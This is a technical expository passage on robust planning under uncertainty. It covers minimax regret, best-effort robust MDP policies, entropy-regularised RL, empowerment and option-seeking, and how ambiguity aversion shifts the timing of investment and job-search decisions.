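The worst-case rule gives no guidance when some possible environment is hopeless. Dennis and colleagues trained agents in mazes designed by an adversary. An adversary that only minimised the agent's return built mazes with no route to the goal, which taught the agent nothing. Regret is zero in such a maze because no policy could have done better, so an adversary that maximises regret has to build difficult but solvable mazes. In one human-designed labyrinth, agents trained with regret reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% after worst-case training and none after training on random mazes.

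Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, applied the same idea to a different problem. A simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner during training. A mouse that always runs to the corner does almost perfectly on average. They prove that if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rarer than the training method's margin of error, training for the average can produce a policy that goes to the corner even when the cheese is somewhere else. They also prove that a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum is within ε of optimal for any mixture of mazes. The policy can see the maze, so the minimum is zero, and a policy within ε of it loses at most ε in any maze.

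In the experiments, training on random mazes failed unless the cheese was away from the corner in at least about 10% of them. All the regret-based methods succeeded when that share was 1%, and some succeeded when it was lower.

A planner who does not know the dynamics has a weaker guarantee, because she can't have zero regret under every model. The shopkeeper's largest regret is 0.5 if she runs the trial and 5 if she never does, so minimax regret leads her to run it, as averaging does.

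### Keeping the guarantee and breaking ties

A more modest proposal keeps the worst-case rule. Suppose a robot earns nothing in one room and 1 per step in the next. One action opens the door with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0, the door never opens, and every policy returns zero. All policies are therefore optimal for a robust planner, although the second action is better whenever ξ is positive.

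*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives a principled way to break such ties. One policy strictly dominates another if it returns at least as much under every member of the uncertainty set and more under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. Abate and colleagues look for policies that are both best-effort and worst-case optimal, and prove that such a policy always exists for the s-rectangular sets they study.

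Their algorithm runs robust value iteration and keeps every policy that is optimal in the worst case. If several remain, it keeps those with the highest best-case return. If policies still tie, it compares how quickly their returns rise as the dynamics move away from the worst case, and then how little they lose as the dynamics move back from the best case.

Abate and colleagues tested parts of this on grids where a robot may slip. With 900 states, robust value iteration took 163 seconds. Adding the best-case run raised the total to 274 seconds, while using the rate of increase instead raised it to only 172. In PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, the best-case run roughly doubled the time on small grids, from 2 seconds to 4, but added only about 11% with 10,000 states. Without that run, PRISM chose the best-effort action in 21% to 90% of states, depending largely on the order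 in which the actions were listed.

Tie-breaking does not help plan A, whose worst case is strictly lower than plan B's. It also leaves some choices open, such as between a plan that returns 4, 4 and 9 and one that returns 4, 8 and 8, where neither dominates the other. The algorithm takes the first because of the 9, even though the second has the higher average. Minimax regret has a similar gap, because a planner can limit her largest regret and still do needlessly badly in other cases. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can stall for this reason, and proposes a refinement that keeps the bound on regret while the agent keeps improving in other environments.

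### The worst-case side's reply

Defenders of the worst-case rule answer that a prior can give too little weight to the true model. If model 3 is true, the averaging planner expects 7 from plan A and gets 1. The theorem about the optimizer's curse doesn't rule this out, because it holds on average over models drawn from her prior, and the true model may not be drawn from it. Learning doesn't always correct the error either. If the shopkeeper had put the chance of success at 5%, she would have valued the trial at 4.78, refused it, and never found out that she was wrong.

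CVaR reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. At α = 0.05, a model with a prior probability of 0.001 can receive a weight of at most 0.02, and a model with a prior probability of zero still receives no weight. A planner can go further by keeping a set of priors and planning for the worst of them, as infra-Bayesian agents do.

Critics can reply that choosing an uncertainty set also takes judgement, and that a set guarantees nothing if it leaves out the true dynamics. This is fair, but a set requires a weaker assumption than a prior, because it only has to contain the true dynamics, while a prior's weights also have to be roughly right. The disagreement is therefore partly about evidence, since a planner can defend her weights if she has good records of similar cases but often can't in a new situation.

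Minimax regret needs no weights, but its choice depends on which alternatives the planner lists. Suppose she learns of a plan C that returns 0, 0 and 12. The best possible return under model 3 is now 12 instead of 4, so the largest regrets become 11 for A, 8 for B and 10 for C. She switches from A to B because of a plan she doesn't choose. Adding C doesn't change the average or worst-case return of A or B, so a planner using either of those rules would keep her original choice. In an MDP, the alternatives are all the policies the available actions allow, so a regret-minimising planner's choice can depend on whether the modeller included an action the planner would never take.

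## The case that robust agents keep many routes open

The simplest argument that robust planning favours states with many successors is that an agent with several routes can still use another if one closes. Suppose someone who works across a river can live in either of two villages. The first has one bridge and a short commute, so a working day there is worth 10 units to her. The second has three bridges, all further from her work, so a day there is worth 8 whichever bridge she uses. If every bridge is always open, she should live in the first village. If a flood may close any one bridge, her worst day is worth 0 in the first village and 8 in the second, so a robust planner chooses the second. This result depends on how many bridges can close at once and on whether she hears of a closure before she sets out, which a later section examines.

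The most developed support for this view comes from a learning method that researchers built mainly to help agents explore.

### A reward for choosing at random

Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, also known as maximum-entropy or MaxEnt reinforcement learning, pays an agent for being unpredictable as well as for earning rewards. It maximises

$$J(\pi; p, r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln \pi(a)$$

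Here p is the dynamics, T is the number of steps, and α is the temperature, which sets the weight on entropy. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and ln n if it chooses evenly among n actions. The best policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the action's value, including expected future entropy. It therefore takes equally good actions equally often and rarely takes bad ones.

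A state with n equally good actions is worth α ln n more than a state with only one. In the river example, the second village, which has three bridges, is worth 8 + α ln 3 a day, which is more than 10 once the temperature α is above about 1.8. No bridge ever closes in this calculation, so the agent prefers that village only because it can be less predictable there.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) connects this preference with robustness by proving that the objective is equivalent to a game in which an adversary chooses the rewards. In a simple version with α = 1, the adversary must add a bonus u(a) to every action, subject to $\sum_a e^{-u(a)} \le 1$. If the agent always crosses the same bridge, the adversary can make the bonus there almost zero by putting large bonuses on the other bridges. If the agent chooses evenly between two bridges,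 the adversary's best choice is a bonus of ln 2 on each. In general, the smallest average bonus the adversary can arrange equals the agent's entropy.

Eysenbach and Levine also showed that random choice helps an agent that doesn't know its goal. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has illness A with probability 0.8 and illness B with probability 0.2, and each illness has its own drug. The doctor follows the same rule at every visit and doesn't remember which drugs have failed. Always prescribing the drug for A would never cure a patient with B. The rule that minimises the expected number of visits prescribes each drug with probability proportional to the square root of the probability of its illness. Here that means choosing the drug for A with probability 2/3 and the drug for B with probability 1/3, which takes 1.8 visits on average. Eysenbach and Levine prove that entropy-regularised learning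 finds such rules with a suitable reward. But a doctor with a memory could try the drug for A and then the drug for B, which would take only 1.2 visits on average. Keeping several routes in use is valuable here partly because the agent can't learn from its failures.

### A guarantee for changed dynamics

Neither of these results covers an adversary that changes the dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, extended the argument to that case. To be robust for a positive reward r, the agent has to train on a different, pessimistic reward:

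$$\bar r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \frac{1}{T}\ln r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)$$

The logarithm makes low rewards count for more, as it does for someone who dislikes risk. The second term, the entropy of the next state, favours states where the dynamics are already random. If the dynamics are equally random in every state, the agent can ignore this term.

With α = 1, the theorem states that the worst-case return is at least

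$$\min_{\tilde p \in \tilde{\mathcal{P}}(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tilde p}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;\ge\; T \exp\big(J(\pi; p, \bar r)\big)$$

where the robust set $\tilde{\mathcal{P}}(\pi)$ contains all dynamics $\tilde p$ that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \sum_{a',s'} \frac{p(s' \mid s_t,a')}{\tilde p(s' \mid s_t,a')}\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

The proof has three steps. The first rewrites the return under the adversary's dynamics as an average over the training dynamics, with each transition weighted by $\tilde p/p$. Taking logarithms turns these weights into deductions from the log reward, so a change in the dynamics acts as a change in the reward. The second step replaces the limit ε with a penalty on large deductions. The third finds the worst deductions, as in the game with bonuses. This gives the joint entropy of the action and the next state, which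 is why both appear in the bound.

As printed, the inequality leaves out a constant. Suppose an agent has two actions with deterministic outcomes and receives a reward of 1 at each of ten steps, so the return is 10 under any dynamics. For a policy that tosses a fair coin at every step, J is 10 ln 2, so the printed formula implies a return of at least 10 × 2¹⁰, or 10,240. The second step of the proof drops a term equal to −ε. Restoring it gives the bound T exp(J − ε). The smallest ε that admits even the unchanged dynamics is 10 ln 2, which makes the bound 10, equal to the actual return.

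The main claim still holds after this correction. For any fixed ε, the policy with the highest J also has the highest guaranteed return, so entropy-regularised learning does maximise a lower bound on a robust objective. The correction matters more for the role of entropy. Eysenbach and Levine prove that ε is at least as large as the policy's total entropy, and conclude that a higher temperature gives a larger robust set. But each extra unit of policy entropy raises J and this minimum ε equally, so more entropy protects against more dynamics without raising the guaranteed return. For changes to the reward, an appendix reports that a higher temperature instead shrinks the set of rewards that the guarantee covers.

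A lower bound also can't show that predictable policies are fragile. In the ten-step example, an agent that always takes the first action has a bound of about 0.01 with the same ε, but it earns 10 under any dynamics, just like the agent that tosses a coin.

The robust set is an odd fit for an argument about closed roads, because the adversary may make a reliable bridge fail half the time but may not close it completely in any state the agent can reach. The ratio in the set's definition grows when the adversary makes a common transition rare, and becomes infinite when a possible transition becomes impossible. The adversary may still add new successors. A KL ball instead lets it remove successors but never add them. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their set differs from the standard ones, and that entropy-regularised learning may not be robust over a KL ball.

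### Obstacles, pegs and changed masses

In one experiment, Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal on an empty table, then put a row of blocks roughly halfway along the direct path without retraining the arm. An ordinary policy pushed the puck along the same route every time and almost always hit the blocks. The entropy-regularised policy used many routes and often got round them.

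The agent gets the benefit that the bridge argument predicts, but it does so by spreading its attempts across several routes. If a policy chooses among three routes at random with equal probability and an adversary blocks one of them, the policy fails a third of the time. A planner that could see which routes were blocked and choose again would not need to randomise.

A peg-insertion task tested the worst case more directly. For each policy, a search algorithm looked for the most harmful way to displace the hole. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the entropy-regularised policy still solved the task, and beyond that neither did. In another test, Eysenbach and Levine knocked the puck aside 20 steps into an episode, and only the policy with the highest temperature coped with large knocks.

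Eysenbach and Levine also compared entropy-regularised learning with two algorithms by Chen Tessler and colleagues that use adversarial training, changing the masses of the simulated bodies after training. With a high temperature, entropy-regularised learning did at least as well as these purpose-built algorithms, although it is much simpler. It loses this advantage with a low temperature, and Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness appears only when the temperature is relatively high.

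Adding random noise to an ordinary policy doesn't have the same effect, because where an agent varies its route matters more than how many routes it uses. In one navigation task, the agent first had to pass penalised areas and then cross open space. The entropy-regularised policy acted predictably near the penalised areas and varied its route in the open, where it often got round a new L-shaped obstacle. The ordinary policy could get round the obstacle only with so much added noise that it also strayed into the penalised areas.

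### Counting the actions that keep an agent safe

That distinction is central to *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025), which studies agents that must never enter certain failure states. Other states lead to failure whatever the agent does, such as when a car is too close to a cliff to brake in time. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. A viable action is one that keeps the agent inside it.

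A safe policy uses only viable actions, so its entropy in state s satisfies

$$\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) \le \ln\big(\text{number of viable actions in } s\big)$$

An agent that collects entropy over many steps therefore has a reason to avoid states with few viable actions, and states that tend to lead to them. The effect weakens with distance, because the agent discounts later entropy and may still turn away before it gets there.

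Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a fenced cliff, a grid whose bottom row has three cliff cells in the middle. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the right-hand column, with a penalty of 1 for every move. It has four actions in most cells but only three beside the cliff, where the fence blocks one. The maximum entropy per step is therefore ln 4 (1.39) with four actions and ln 3 (1.10) beside the fence. Multiplied by a temperature of 4, the difference is 1.15, slightly more than the penalty for one extra move.

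At low temperatures, the agent's most likely path runs close to the cliff. As the temperature rises, the path moves farther away and gets longer. Massiani and colleagues prove that the policy's total discounted entropy never falls as the temperature rises, and that the policy approaches one that maximises entropy alone. Under that policy, an agent that starts on the left of the grid heads for the top left corner and never reaches the goal, while one that starts on the right heads for a target cell.

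The corner has four actions but only three successors, because an action that runs into the edge of the grid leaves the agent where it is. In a target cell, all four actions do this, so the cell's only successor is itself. A cell beside the fence has three actions that lead to three different cells. The agent gives up three successors for one because entropy depends on how many actions it can use, even if they all have the same result. For the same reason, fitting a lift with ten identical buttons for the same floor would raise the entropy available there by ln 10 without letting anyone reach a new floor.

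Adding up viable actions along a path can also be misleading. Steve Heim and colleagues proposed the number of viable actions in a state as a measure of its robustness, and Massiani and colleagues give a counterexample to summing that measure along a path. A similar case has two junctions. The first has three viable exits, one to open ground and two to a narrow ledge where only one action is ever safe. The second has two exits, both to open ground. An agent heading for open ground gets a higher total by going through the first junction, but a random slip there puts it on the ledge two times in three.

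Measuring the entropy of the policy avoids this mistake, because the agent gets credit only for actions it takes. With four safe actions on open ground and a discount factor of 0.9, the maximum discounted entropy the agent can collect is 12.5 from the first junction and 13.2 from the second.

### A pendulum that stands up straighter

A learner usually doesn't know in advance which actions are viable. Massiani and colleagues prove that it doesn't need to know this if the penalty for failure is large enough. The learned policy still takes unsafe actions with small probability, but its mode, which always takes the most probable action, is safe.

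The penalty has to increase with the temperature, because jumping off the cliff is also an action, and being free to take it adds entropy. In the version of the grid without a fence, a high enough temperature outweighs any fixed penalty, and the agent becomes less safe. Rewarding entropy favours safety only if something else already makes the unsafe actions unattractive.

Massiani and colleagues then tested the modes of learned policies on two standard simulations. A pendulum starts upright and earns more reward the closer it leans to 40 degrees. Its motor is too weak to hold it at that angle, and leaning 90 degrees counts as failure. A one-legged robot, the hopper, earns reward for staying upright and hopping forward. They trained the policies without noise, then added a random disturbance to every action. At a noise level of 2 for the pendulum, or 1 for the hopper, disturbances can be as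 large as the agent's strongest action. The table gives the share of episodes without a failure, averaged over 25 training runs at each temperature.

| Temperature | Pendulum, noise 1.0 | Pendulum, noise 1.6 | Pendulum, noise 2.0 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise 0.5 | Hopper, noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
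| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

The gain is large and fairly consistent for the pendulum, but the hopper results vary more. At a temperature of 0.8 and full noise, the hopper's average of 42% has a standard deviation of 42 percentage points, so some training runs produced robust policies and others fragile ones. The highest temperature also made the hopper less reliable when there was no noise.

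These policies don't randomise when they run, so their robustness comes from the states they visit, not from spreading attempts over several routes as it did with the puck. The pendulum stays closer to upright, where it gets less reward but has more room to recover. The hopper moves more slowly, and in some runs at high temperatures it learns to stand still. The table counts standing still as a success because the measure records only whether the robot fell.

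This evidence is for random disturbances, which push the pendulum left as often as right, whereas an adversary would push it towards failure every time. Massiani and colleagues distinguish their results from the worst-case guarantees of robust control, which keep an agent at a fixed safe distance from failure. Entropy regularisation seems to keep it at a distance only on average, and they leave a precise account of this to future work. They also distinguish avoiding failure from the robustness that Eysenbach and Levine wanted, where the return stays high when the dynamics change. For example, a hopper that stands still may never fall but earn very little return.

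### Empowerment

Empowerment is an older measure that counts outcomes instead of actions. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a goal for agents that have no particular task. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, trace a similar idea to the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, whose maxim was "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices".

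Empowerment is the most information that an agent could send to its own later sensors by choosing its actions. For sequences of n actions, it is the channel capacity

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\ldots,a_n)} I\big(A_1,\ldots,A_n;\, S_n\big)$$

where I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the later sensor state $S_n$ that comes from knowing the actions. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do and not what it does. If the dynamics are deterministic, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor states that the agent can reach in n steps. An agent that can move in four directions on an endless grid, and can sense its position, has a one-step empowerment of 2 bits.

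A target cell beside the cliff has zero empowerment, the lowest possible value, because every action there has the same result. The ten lift buttons also add nothing to empowerment. Empowerment is therefore much closer than policy entropy to the idea of keeping many successor states within reach.

Noise reduces empowerment. Suppose an agent has two actions, each of which leads to its own outcome. If the actions always work, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. If each action leads to the other's outcome one time in ten, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If each action is equally likely to lead to either outcome, empowerment is zero, although both outcomes remain possible. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore avoids places where its actions have random effects. The pessimistic reward of Eysenbach and Levine gives a bonus for random dynamics, so the two approaches differ in how they treat noisy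 states, even though both seem to favour keeping options open.

Salge and colleagues used empowerment to control agents in a simulated world of blocks. The agents rebuilt their surroundings, avoided hazards, and made more of the world accessible. Agents with different bodies left behind different structures. Because the agents had not been given a task, their behavior is a clear example of option-seeking.

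Salge and colleagues' work is not an example of robust planning, though, because they assumed that each agent already had an exact model of the effects of its actions. They note that an agent with an incomplete model may mistake its ignorance of a state for noise and stay away, even if exploring that state would increase its empowerment in the long run. An agent that seeks options using an estimated model may therefore avoid unfamiliar ones.

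Pendulums show another difference between having options and being robust. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) gave a controller the equations of motion but no reward, and had it increase its empowerment at every step. The controller looked only half a second ahead, and its motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly. It swung the pendulum back and forth, brought it upright after about 13 seconds, and balanced it there. The same method balanced a double pendulum and a pole on a moving cart.

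The controller steers the pendulum toward the upright position because the pendulum is most sensitive there, and a small push leads to very different futures. But Tiomkin and colleagues point out that, in their approximation, the dynamics amplify outside disturbances exactly as they amplify the agent's actions. The upright position is good for an agent that can correct each disturbance before it grows. A pendulum hanging straight down has little empowerment, but it needs no correction, and a small push hardly moves it.

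## The case that worst-case planners give up options early

Keeping options open usually means accepting something worse, such as a longer commute or a lower reward, so it matters how much an agent will give up to do it. Economists have studied this tradeoff in irreversible decisions that can be postponed, such as whether a firm builds a factory now or waits, or whether a worker takes a job or keeps looking. Only waiting keeps both choices available. In the simplest models, worst-case planning makes people act sooner, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it favoured open options.

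When the probabilities are known, the right to wait is valuable because its holder can act if the news is good and do nothing if it is bad. Greater risk makes this right more valuable, because it raises the possible gains without adding to the losses of someone who hasn't committed. The economist Avinash Dixit summed up this approach as "a theory of optimal inertia".

### An investor who doubts the next rise

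*Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004) begins with a project that costs 145. It is worth 100 now, and its value rises or falls by half in each of the next two periods. The investor can invest once, at any of the three dates, and receives the project's value on that date. Her discount factor is 0.2, so a payoff one period away is worth only a fifth as much to her today.

The value reaches 225 only after two rises in a row, and investing then gains 80. After one rise the value is 150, and investing immediately gains 5. If the chance of another rise is one half, waiting is worth 0.2 × ½ × 80 = 8, so she waits. After an initial fall she never invests, because the value can't get above 75. The opportunity is therefore worth 0.2 × ½ × 8 = 0.8 today, while investing today would lose 45.

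Now suppose she thinks the chance of a rise could be either 1/2 or 1/4, and plans for the worse of the two.

| | Chance is 1/2 | Chance may be 1/2 or 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Investing after one rise | 5 | 5 |
| Waiting after one rise | 8 | 4 |
| Value of the opportunity today | 0.8 | 0.25 |

She now invests after one rise. Her doubt halves the value of waiting but doesn't change the 5 she gets from investing immediately, because she knows what the project is worth on the day she buys it. Extra risk, by contrast, raises the value of waiting. If the project's value were equally likely to rise or fall by 60% in the second move, instead of 50%, waiting after one rise would be worth 9.5.

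The result in this example depends heavily on the low discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting after one rise would be worth 18 even at a chance of 1/4, and the investor would buy early only if she thought the chance could be below about 7%. Ambiguity would still lower the value of waiting, but it would have to be severe to change her decision.

### Why a larger set of priors means less waiting

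The general problem is one of optimal stopping. In each period, the planner sees a state x and either stops, which pays Ω(x) and ends the problem, or continues, which pays r(x) now and leaves her with the same choice next period. Her set of priors $\mathcal{P}(x)$ contains every distribution of the next state that she considers possible. The value of her position satisfies

$$V(x) = \max\Big\{\, \Omega(x),\;\; r(x) + \gamma \min_{Q \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[V(x')\big] \Big\}$$

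This is the robust Bellman equation for an sa-rectangular set with two actions. The minimum applies only to continuing, because a planner who stops knows what she will get.

Miao and Wang take this recursion from a 1994 model by Epstein and Wang, which applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule one period at a time. A planner who follows the recursion never has a reason to abandon an earlier plan. If she instead started from a set of priors over whole histories, that set would need an extra restriction to guarantee the same consistency.

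Miao and Wang compare two planners who differ only in their sets of priors. If one planner's set contains the other's in every state, her value V is no higher in any state, and she stops no later. They assume that:

- payoffs are bounded, continuous and increasing in x;
- a better state today makes better states more likely tomorrow;
- a single threshold separates the states where each planner stops from those where she continues.

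The proof uses value iteration, with both planners starting from the same initial guess. A minimum over a larger set cannot exceed the minimum over a smaller one, so after one update the planner with the larger set has values that are no higher. At the next update, she again takes the minimum over a larger set, now starting from values that are no higher, so her new values are no higher either. The same reasoning applies to every later update. Because the update is a contraction, the guesses converge to the two planners' true values, which are therefore in the same order.

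Both planners get the same Ω(x) from stopping, but continuing is worth no more to the planner with the larger set. She therefore stops in every state where the other planner does, and perhaps in some more, so she stops no later than the other whatever path the state takes. This argument doesn't require the stopping rule to have a single threshold.

Pessimism reduces the value of the option to wait, but that value never becomes negative, however large the set is. The planner can always stop at once, so V(x) is at least Ω(x).

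Enough ambiguity can eliminate the value of waiting to invest. A common way to vary the amount of ambiguity is ε-contamination, in which the planner gives weight 1 − ε to her best estimate of the distribution and lets an adversary choose any distribution for the remaining weight ε. Miao and Wang apply this to a project whose value follows the same distribution in every period. At ε = 1, the investor sees no value in waiting and buys as soon as the project is worth more than it costs.

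Whether waiting becomes worthless depends on how the adversary is limited. *Robust Investment Decisions and The Value of Waiting to Invest* (Flor and Hesel, 2011) penalises the adversary for moving away from the nominal model instead of confining it to a set. It also finds that ambiguity aversion makes a firm invest at a lower project value. But if the nominal growth rate is high enough relative to volatility, the firm still waits until the project is worth more than it costs, however averse to ambiguity the firm is.

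### Settling for a lower wage

A job seeker's reservation wage is the lowest wage she will accept. In *Search under the Knightian Uncertainty*, Nishimura and Ozaki (2001) show that spreading out the wage distribution around the same mean raises the reservation wage, but reducing the worker's confidence in the distribution lowers it. In a January 2004 draft, Miao and Wang also find that reduced confidence lowers the reservation wage, using John McCall's 1970 model, in which an accepted job pays the same wage forever.

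Suppose a worker gets one offer a month, which her best estimate places anywhere between 0 and 100 with equal probability. She receives a benefit of 20 for each month she stays unemployed, and her discount factor is 0.9. Under ε-contamination, her reservation wage w satisfies

$$w = 20 + 9\,(1-\varepsilon)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(w' - w,\, 0)\big]$$

where w′ is the next offer and the expectation uses her best estimate. The last term is the value of hoping for something better. With no ambiguity, she holds out for 67.5. At ε = 0.5 she accepts 58.6, and at ε = 1 she accepts anything above her benefit. If her best estimate is in fact right, she looks at 3.1 offers on average in the first case and 2.4 in the second.

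*An Experimental Test of a Search Model under Knightian Uncertainty* (Asano, Okudaira and Sasaki, 2011) tested this in a laboratory, where subjects searched for points instead of wages. When subjects did not know the distribution of points, they lowered the minimum they would accept and searched for less time on average. This fits the theory, but it doesn't establish that any subject was minimising over a set of priors. Subjects who don't know the distribution can also learn about it from the offers they see, which could change when they stop.

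Data on executives also support this case. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, Izhakian and Yermack constructed a measure of ambiguity and found that executives tend to exercise their stock options earlier when it is high and later when the share price is volatile. These are regression results, so they depend on how well the measure separates ambiguity from risk.

### When the doubt begins after the decision

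The worker and the investor both escape ambiguity by acting, but a firm that builds a factory may be taking it on, because its profits depend on a market it doesn't yet understand. *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) studies a firm that owns a patent and must build a factory to use it.

A two-year example with made-up figures and no discounting illustrates their reasoning. The factory costs 100 to build. If the firm builds it now, it earns 35 this year. Next year it earns 160 in a boom or 40 in a slump, and then the patent expires. If the firm waits, it builds only in a boom, for a gain of 60.

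| Beliefs about next year | Build now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a boom is 1/2 | 35 | 30 | Build |
| Chance of a boom may be 1/2 or 1/4 | 5 | 15 | Wait |
| Chance is 1/2, but profits are 180 or 20 | 35 | 40 | Wait |

The probabilities in the middle row led the investor to act early, but here they lead the firm to wait. Ambiguity lowers the value of building now by 30 and the value of waiting by only 15, because a firm that has waited can still avoid the slump by not building.

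The last row adds risk instead. Risk and ambiguity both lead the firm to wait, but risk raises the value of the patent from 35 to 40, while ambiguity lowers it from 35 to 15. Nishimura and Ozaki prove that this contrast also holds in a continuous-time model, where profits grow at an average rate μ with volatility σ. They measure ambiguity by a number κ, which makes the worst possible growth rate μ − κσ. If ρ is the discount rate, a finished factory that currently earns π a year is worth

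$$W = \frac{\pi}{\rho - \mu + \kappa\sigma}$$

The result can look contradictory because, with more ambiguity, the firm builds at a lower factory value but a higher profit. The figures below are for a cost of 100, a discount rate of 20%, estimated growth of 10% and volatility of 20%.

| κ | Worst growth rate | Factory value needed | Annual profit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 235 | 23.5 |
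| 0.25 | 5% | 167 | 25.0 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 137 | 27.4 |

This firm builds when profit reaches the level in the profit column. A more pessimistic firm demands a smaller margin over the cost, but it also values any given profit less. The second effect is larger, so ambiguity does delay investment when profits remain ambiguous after the firm builds.

If the firm instead received the project's market value in cash on the day it acted, and was unsure how fast that value would grow, the same calculation would apply with the value column as the trigger, and the firm would act sooner, at 137 instead of 235. Nishimura and Ozaki explain the difference from their job-search result in the same way, because accepting a job ends the worker's uncertainty, while the firm's uncertainty begins when it builds a factory.

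Miao and Wang brought the two results into one framework. In their January 2004 draft, they concluded that ambiguity makes people act earlier. In the October revision, they added cases in which the payoff from stopping is itself ambiguous, and in the abstract of the 2011 published version, they write that ambiguity "may accelerate or delay" the decision.

A variant of the job seeker's problem shows why the effect of ambiguity changes direction. In this variant, she can buy a business for 450 instead of taking a job. Its monthly profit is drawn anew each month from the same distribution as the wage offers, and she sees this month's profit before deciding. She receives no benefit while she waits. Without ambiguity, she buys once the month's profit reaches 63. At ε = 0.1 she waits for 73, and at ε = 0.2 for 92. In the original problem, ε = 0.2 lowers her reservation wage from 67.5 to 64.7.

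If she owns, the adversary can hurt her in every future month. While she waits, it can only take away the months good enough to make her buy, and even then only the profit above her threshold. The adversary therefore reduces the value of owning more than the value of waiting.

Firms that can invest in stages hold back similarly. Ferrari, Li and Riedel (2020), in *A Knightian Irreversible Investment Problem*, consider a firm that can add any amount of capacity at any time but can never sell it. In the version they solve explicitly, more ambiguity about demand leads the firm to invest less.

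### Towards the less ambiguous side

Ambiguity sometimes encourages waiting and sometimes discourages it, even though waiting leaves more choices open than acting does in all of these models. The planner gives up the option early if the irreversible step would reduce the ambiguity she faces, and keeps the option if the step would increase it.

Often the values of continuing and of stopping are both ambiguous, and the decision depends on which loses more in the worst case. Miao and Wang illustrate this with a firm that can close down. Suppose its monthly revenue is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, its costs are 30 a month, and it can sell its premises for 300. With a discount factor of 0.9, it closes when revenue drops below about 48. If it doubts its revenue forecast, with ε = 0.2, it closes at 52, because staying open now looks worse. If it also fears that the premises might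 fetch only 250, it stays open until revenue drops below 44. It is then less willing to close than it was without ambiguity, even though ambiguity has lowered the value of both choices.

A delay between committing to a project and receiving its payoff can make ambiguity postpone investment instead of hastening it. In *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty* (Delaney, 2022), an investor commits to a project that opens δ years later, when she pays its cost and receives its value as a lump sum. She commits once the value she expects on opening day, under the worst-case growth rate $\mu - \kappa\sigma$, reaches the threshold for a project with no delay. The value she needs on the day she commits is therefore that threshold multiplied by $e^{(\kappa\sigma - \mu)\delta}$.

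With the figures used for the factory, a five-year delay lowers the threshold at which an investor with no ambiguity commits from 235 to 142, because she expects the project to grow before it opens. At κ = 1.5, she fears that it will shrink by 20% a year, so she commits only at 297 with the delay, compared with 109 without it. Delaney proves that, for any delay, enough ambiguity makes the investor wait longer than she would with neither delay nor ambiguity. Receiving the lump sum immediately would settle her doubts about the project's growth, but with a five-year delay those doubts reduce what she expects to receive.

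The recursion leaves out learning as a reason to wait. The set of priors depends only on the current state, so watching the market for a year does not narrow it. A firm that could find out the true growth rate by waiting might therefore wait longer than these models predict, if the information would improve its worst case. The shopkeeper's one-month trial did not improve the worst case.

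## The case that pessimistic agents stay with what they know

The investors and firms in the previous section faced a fixed amount of ambiguity, but a planner that estimates its uncertainty from data faces less ambiguity where it has more experience. Its uncertainty set is widest for the actions it has tried least, so worst-case planning penalizes those actions even when they have no other drawback. The planner can then settle into a few safe states only because it has more data on them.

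Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, calculate the size of this effect for a planner with a Bayesian posterior over the dynamics. The planner chooses a quantile α and values each action by the α-quantile, over the posterior, of the expected value of the next state. At α = 0.1 it is a pessimist, at 0.5 it is roughly neutral, and above 0.5 it is an optimist. With enough data, the average error that this introduces into the expected next-state value is about

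$$z_\alpha \, \frac{\text{standard deviation of the next state's value}}{\sqrt{\text{number of times tried}}}$$

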